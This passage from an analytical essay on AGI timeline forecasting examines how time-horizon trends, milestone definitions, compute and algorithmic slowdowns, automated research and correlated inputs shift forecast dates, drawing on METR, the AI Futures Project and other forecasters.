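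The argument from infinity is also weaker than it seems, because a horizon can become infinite while AI remains unreliable. Suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of one-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon under METR's formula is two hours if b is 0.41, about 17 hours if b is 0.1 and 275 hours if b is 0.05. If b is zero, the agent succeeds at 60% of tasks of every length, so its horizon is infinite even though it fails at 40% of one-hour tasks. OpenAI's figures suggest a shift in this direction, since the implied b fell from about 0.7 in March to 0.5 in October.

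AI could do almost all cognitive work with a long but finite time horizon, since few people work alone on a single task for ten years. AGI therefore doesn't require an infinite horizon, and exponential growth can reach any finite one. Faster-than-exponential growth is plausible, especially if long projects need few extra skills, but it doesn't follow from the definition of AGI alone.

### Different definitions of the milestone

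Some forecasts with very different dates concern different milestones:

| Forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, early 2026 | AI can replace a leading developer's whole coding staff | mid-2030 |
| Academic survey, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Academic survey, 2023 | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, 2026 | AI is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |

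In the 2023 survey, wording alone made a large difference to the answers. The academics' median dates for machines that can do every task and machines that can do every job were 69 years apart, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Their answers also differed depending on whether they were asked for the probability by a given year or the year for a given probability.

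The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI so strictly that a single occupation in which AI falls short is enough to delay the milestone. AI that did almost all cognitive work at least as well as typical workers would count as AGI under this report's definition but not under the institute's. The 2050 median also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel's median probability of that is 80%. Together, the two medians imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so a median that included the possibility of no AGI this century would be later than 2050.

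If progress stays fast, different definitions of AGI can't explain the whole gap between forecasts of 2030 and 2050. Even if the last occupation is 1,000 times behind software, AI would need only about ten more doublings to cover it, which would take about three to six years at the rates since 2019. At 19 months per doubling, the rate implied by Whitfill and colleagues' forecast after compute slows, they would take almost 16 years. A demanding definition therefore leads to a much later date mainly when the forecaster also expects progress to slow before AI meets it.

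## Which assumptions move the date most

The running example can show how much the distance to AGI matters compared with other assumptions. From January 2027, training compute grows 4x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year. In the slowdown cases, compute later grows more slowly.

### One change at a time

The table gives the years until AI crosses a threshold 3, 6 or 9 orders of magnitude away. Each of the last three rows changes one assumption in the third row.

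| Case | 3 orders | 6 orders | 9 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 2.8 | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| Compute growth falls to 1.5x after two years, algorithms keep their pace | 3.3 | 7.9 | 12.5 |
| Compute growth falls to 1.5x after two years, algorithms slow in proportion | 4.7 | 14.2 | 23.7 |
| The slowdown comes after three years instead of two | 2.8 | 11.8 | 21.3 |
| Compute growth falls to 2x instead of 1.5x | 3.6 | 9.1 | 14.7 |
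| AI speeds up algorithmic research as it improves | 2.5 | 7.3 | 10.9 |

A short formula gives the delay in each case without feedback from AI research. As before, D is the distance to the threshold in orders of magnitude, s is the number of years before the slowdown, and g₁ and g₂ are the orders of magnitude gained per year before and after it. When the slowdown begins, D − g₁ × s orders of magnitude remain. Each would have taken 1/g₁ years at the old speed and takes 1/g₂ years at the new one, so

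delay = (D − g₁ × s) × (1/g₂ − 1/g₁).

If AI crosses the threshold before the slowdown, there is no delay. In the proportional case, each order of magnitude that remains when the slowdown begins takes 3.17 years instead of 0.93, which adds 2.24 years. If the threshold is 6 orders away and the slowdown begins after two years, 3.84 orders remain and the delay is 8.6 years. If algorithms keep their pace, the delay is 2.3 years.

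The timing of the slowdown also matters more when algorithmic progress depends on compute. In that case, an extra year of fast growth covers 1.08 orders of magnitude, which would have taken 3.4 years at the slower speed, so it brings the 6-order threshold and any more distant one forward by 2.4 years. If algorithms keep improving at the same pace after compute growth slows, the extra year saves only about eight months.

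For the 6-order threshold, the assumed distance to AGI has the largest effect on the date. An error of 3 orders of magnitude in either direction moves the date by 9.5 years in the proportional case. Whether algorithms slow along with compute changes the date by 6.3 years, and whether compute growth settles at 1.5x or 2x changes it by 5.1 years. For the 3-order threshold, all six dates fall within about two years of each other, so the details of the slowdown matter little to a forecaster who thinks AGI is that close.

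The proportional case is somewhat too pessimistic because it has algorithmic progress slowing immediately. Under Jones's equation with λ = 1, including the lag described earlier would make the 3-order date about 0.9 years earlier and the other two dates about 1.3 years earlier.

### Adding automated research

The last row of the table assumes that AI doesn't speed up algorithmic progress in January 2027, and that each order of magnitude of effective compute gained after that adds half of the speed progress would have without AI. Algorithms therefore improve twice as fast as they would without AI after two orders of magnitude, and four times as fast after six. The fourfold speed-up is below the median of 8x that Davidson and Houlden expect from full automation. But the multiplier applies to progress, not to research effort, and effort would have to rise much faster than progress because ideas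 get harder to find.

With this feedback, the 6-order threshold is 7.3 years away instead of 14.2. It would be 3.5 years away if compute growth never slowed, so the slowdown delays the threshold by 3.7 years, compared with 8.6 without feedback. Automated research shortens the delay, but the slowdown also weakens that effect because AI takes longer to become useful to researchers.

The result depends heavily on how much AI already helps. By the calculation in the section on automated research, METR's estimate of the recent acceleration at Anthropic would mean that AI already makes algorithms there improve about 2.4 times as fast. If the example started from that multiplier instead of 1, it would reach the 6-order threshold in 3.7 years. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3x, which would make the wait 5.7 years, to 3x, which would make it 2.1 years.

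### What moves the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model has far more parameters, but a few account for most of the variation in the date it forecasts for an automated coder. The most important are the current doubling time of the time horizon, the horizon an automated coder would need, and whether each doubling is easier than the last, and none of these is a forecast of compute growth.

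In December 2025, the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gave a date of 2029 with Kokotajlo's median values. When he assumed that the time horizon grows exponentially instead of faster than exponentially, the date was five years later, 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to about four months, in line with the trend since 2024, the date was 2030.

A rough count of doublings gives similar dates. At the time, Kokotajlo thought an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three working years. Opus 4.5 had one of 27 minutes, which is 13.7 doublings short. At 5.5 months each, his median estimate then, the doublings would take until early 2032, and at four months each, until mid-2030. For the 5.5-month rate, the model gives a later date, 2034, probably because growth in compute and hiring slows before the last doublings. At the faster rate, most of the doublings come before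 the slowdown, so the two methods agree.

Kokotajlo doubted that he should hold the other values fixed in this test. He interprets the horizon as the task length beyond which a person does better than the AI, and he expects it to eventually become infinite. Someone who assumes exponential growth therefore needs to interpret it differently, and perhaps to set a different requirement for the automated coder.

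The forecasters changed two of these parameters in April 2026. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo reduced the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland reduced it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the required horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the discussion of that update, the AI Futures Project explained the remaining difference between the two by changing Kokotajlo's values one after another:

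| Values used in the model | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median values | June 2028 |
| The same, with a doubling time of 4.5 months | October 2028 |
| The same, with a required horizon of 125 years instead of one | December 2029 |
| Lifland's median values | November 2029 |

Raising the required horizon from one year to 125 years adds seven doublings. These would take 31 months at a constant 4.5 months each, but they take 14 months in the model because later doublings are faster. How much the required horizon moves the date therefore depends on how much doublings speed up, which is also uncertain. Someone who expects exponential growth has to estimate the required horizon much more carefully than someone who expects each doubling to be easier than the last.

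Kwa's simpler model for METR avoids time horizons for this reason. When he varied its parameters, the date for 99% automation of AI research depended most on how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how slowly better AI leads to more automation. Even a high value for the first gave a date of 2034. The second delayed it to 2036 only if AI had to become more than 37 times as efficient to go from automating 50% of the work to 73%.

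The relative weight of labour and compute made little difference, because both grow quickly in his model. But every simulation uses the same path for compute and human staff, with slower growth after 2029. So his analysis shows which parameters matter if that path is right, but not how much the date depends on the path.

### Replacing the time horizon

In August 2026, the forecasters added two other ways to estimate how capable an automated coder must be. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the required time horizon is unclear, and that perhaps no finite horizon is long enough. The forecasters now give the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading companies.

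In the simplest version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2x now, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20x. Uplift minus one must rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The automated coder would then arrive in about May 2028, counting from August 2026.

Changing the starting point moves this date much less than the time-horizon assumptions do:

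| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Months until an automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Uplift is now 4x, as Anthropic's staff reported | 13 |
| Uplift is now 1.04x, roughly his lower bound | 44 |
| An automated coder requires 32x | 25 |
| Uplift minus one doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |

Even his lower bound gives a date in spring 2030. But the method assumes that uplift keeps doubling at a constant rate, and the evidence for that rate comes largely from staff surveys. The estimated doubling time could still be about right if employees always exaggerate by a similar amount, but it would be too short if they exaggerate more as the tools become popular.

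The third method uses revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, though the update says the forecasters may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views. Because the methods share the same projections of compute and staff, their agreement is some evidence about the required capability, but none about whether inputs will slow when projected.

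### How the forecast moved five years

The largest published revision to these forecasts came in December 2025, when a new model, with Lifland's median values, put the arrival of a superhuman coder five years later than the model from *AI 2027* had. About two of those years, the largest share, came from a lower estimate of how much AI helps before it automates coding. Slower growth in inputs accounted for only about one year.

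The old model neglected that ideas get harder to find, and it also made AI's help grow too quickly between the present and the superhuman coder. Half of the second error came from a programming bug, and the rest came from an optimistic choice of method. New parameter estimates added another year, about 0.6 of it because 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than expected. So most of the five-year revision came from changes to the model, and relatively little came from news about AI progress. The revision would be only 3.25 years if measured from the old model's variant with exponential time horizons, which had given September 2028 instead of January 2027.

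These dates are the model's output with every parameter set to its median value. They can differ from the median of thousands of simulations and from what the forecasters believe. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes newspapers for comparing the single most likely year in the old forecast with the new output for median parameter values. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its most likely year can come well before its median, so this comparison exaggerated the change. Kokotajlo's median for AGI, defined as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026. Lifland's moved from 2031 to 2035.

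In April 2026, both moved their median forecasts for AGI earlier again, by about 1.5 years. In November, after METR's study of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace all human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slowed progress. Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast of the group, had previously given this a 50% chance before 2029.

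This revision depends heavily on how much AI is speeding up research now, and METR's estimate of that is very uncertain. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 below 50%. He warns that when growth is exponential, small differences in how fast it accelerates can greatly change the date. In the example above, METR's range alone moves the 6-order threshold by more than three years.

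### Inputs that fall together

Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter, but it can give a misleading picture of how likely a long delay is. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds that compute slows at the start of 2029, and even odds that algorithmic progress slows then too. For the 6-order threshold, the probabilities depend on whether these are separate events:

| Compute | Algorithms | Years to threshold | Probability if independent | Probability if they slow together |
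|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing | Keep improving | 5.6 | 25% | 50% |
| Keeps growing | Slow | 7.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Slows | Keep improving | 7.9 | 25% | 0% |
| Slows | Slow | 14.2 | 25% | 50% |

If the two inputs slow independently, the chance of waiting more than ten years is 25%. If they always slow together, it rises to 50%, even though the odds for each input are unchanged. The chance of crossing the threshold within six years also doubles. Treating the inputs as independent therefore makes the forecast look more certain than it should.

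Inputs are likely to slow together because developers pay for chips and researchers with the same money, which comes from revenue and from investment that depends on expected revenue. If AI improves more slowly than investors hoped, developers can afford fewer chips and researchers, and progress slows further. Whitfill and colleagues defend their proportional forecast partly on these grounds.

The AI Futures Project's revenue method gives a rough idea of how strongly revenue growth could depend on capability progress. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the leading developer's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That relationship implies that revenue grows 8.6x a year when the index rises 14 points a year, but would grow only 2.9x if progress fell to 7 points a year. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow anyway, since it also depends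 on profit margins and on how much compute developers use to serve customers.

Their model uses this relationship to estimate how a slowdown in data centre construction would affect capabilities and, through them, revenue. But it takes future compute as given, so weaker revenue in a simulation doesn't reduce later chip purchases. A slowdown that began with disappointing revenue could therefore last longer than the model implies.

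Simple extrapolations leave out these joint slowdowns. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) found that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At that pace, the scenario's progression from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. But they expected growth in both training compute and human labour to slow, which would slow progress further unless automated research made up the difference.

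The inputs won't always move together, so a forecaster should ask what is causing a slowdown. Weak demand for AI would reduce all of them. A shortage of chip factories might limit only compute, since demand would remain and developers could spend some of their revenue on more researchers instead. Hiring might also slow because AI had started doing the researchers' work, in which case slower hiring would be a sign of faster progress.

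The other parameters can also be related. Kwa draws his parameters independently, and reaches dates after 2036 only when both of the important ones are unfavourable. If each had a 20% chance of being that unfavourable, the chance of both would be 4% with independent draws, but 20% if they always occurred together. The AI Futures Model allows for some such links. For example, simulations in which coding ability improves quickly also tend to have fast improvement in research taste. In 17% of all simulations, research taste alone would make each doubling of research uplift take less than about 70% as long as the last. Among simulations with a superhuman coder in 2027, the share is 35%.

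Kokotajlo isn't sure that early automation should be correlated with faster progress afterwards. If automation came later, developers would have much more compute by then, and AI might improve extremely fast once it could do the research.

### Why late dates move most

An expected slowdown has less effect on an early median than on the late end of a forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the threshold is within 1 order of magnitude, a 50% chance that it is within 3, and a 90% chance that it is within 9. In the example without feedback, these distances correspond to the following dates:

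| Chance that AGI has arrived | No slowdown | Compute and algorithms slow in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | late 2027 | late 2027 |
| 50% | autumn 2029 | autumn 2031 |
| 90% | spring 2035 | autumn 2050 |

The median moves by about two years, but the 90% date moves by more than 15. Each order of magnitude takes longer after the slowdown, so the same uncertainty about the distance covers more years. Forecasters with early medians can therefore expect a slowdown and barely change them, while someone whose median distance is 9 orders of magnitude has to move their median date by 15 years.

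Published forecasts have this shape. In December 2025, Lifland's 10%, 50% and 90% dates for an automated coder were mid-2027, mid-2032 and 2085, so the second interval was about ten times as long as the first. This is partly due to the slowdown, but Lifland also moved the 90% date from his model's 2062 to 2085 because the model might have left something out. Kokotajlo thought there was a 6% chance that AGI would not have arrived by 2050.

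A later automated coder also lengthens the wait from that point to superintelligence. In the discussion of the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, one of its developers delayed the automated coder to about 2040, once by making later doublings of the time horizon harder and once by lengthening the current doubling time. In both cases superintelligence followed a little over four years later, compared with 2.7 years when the automated coder arrived earlier. He attributed most of the difference to slower compute growth by that date, though he hadn't ruled out that AI automating coding tasks more gradually also contributed.

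The model also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up chip production or economic growth, which could shorten the tail. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, allows for faster chip production by capping the time between the automated coder and AGI in some of his simulations. But he thinks the model is too confident that the automated coder will arrive soon. He lowered the probability that it arrives by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

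The late end of a forecast depends most on the growth rate that compute eventually settles at, which is hard to know in advance. If compute growth fell to 2x a year instead of 1.5x in the example above, the median would be about a year earlier, in summer 2030, and the 90% date would be nine years earlier, in autumn 2041.
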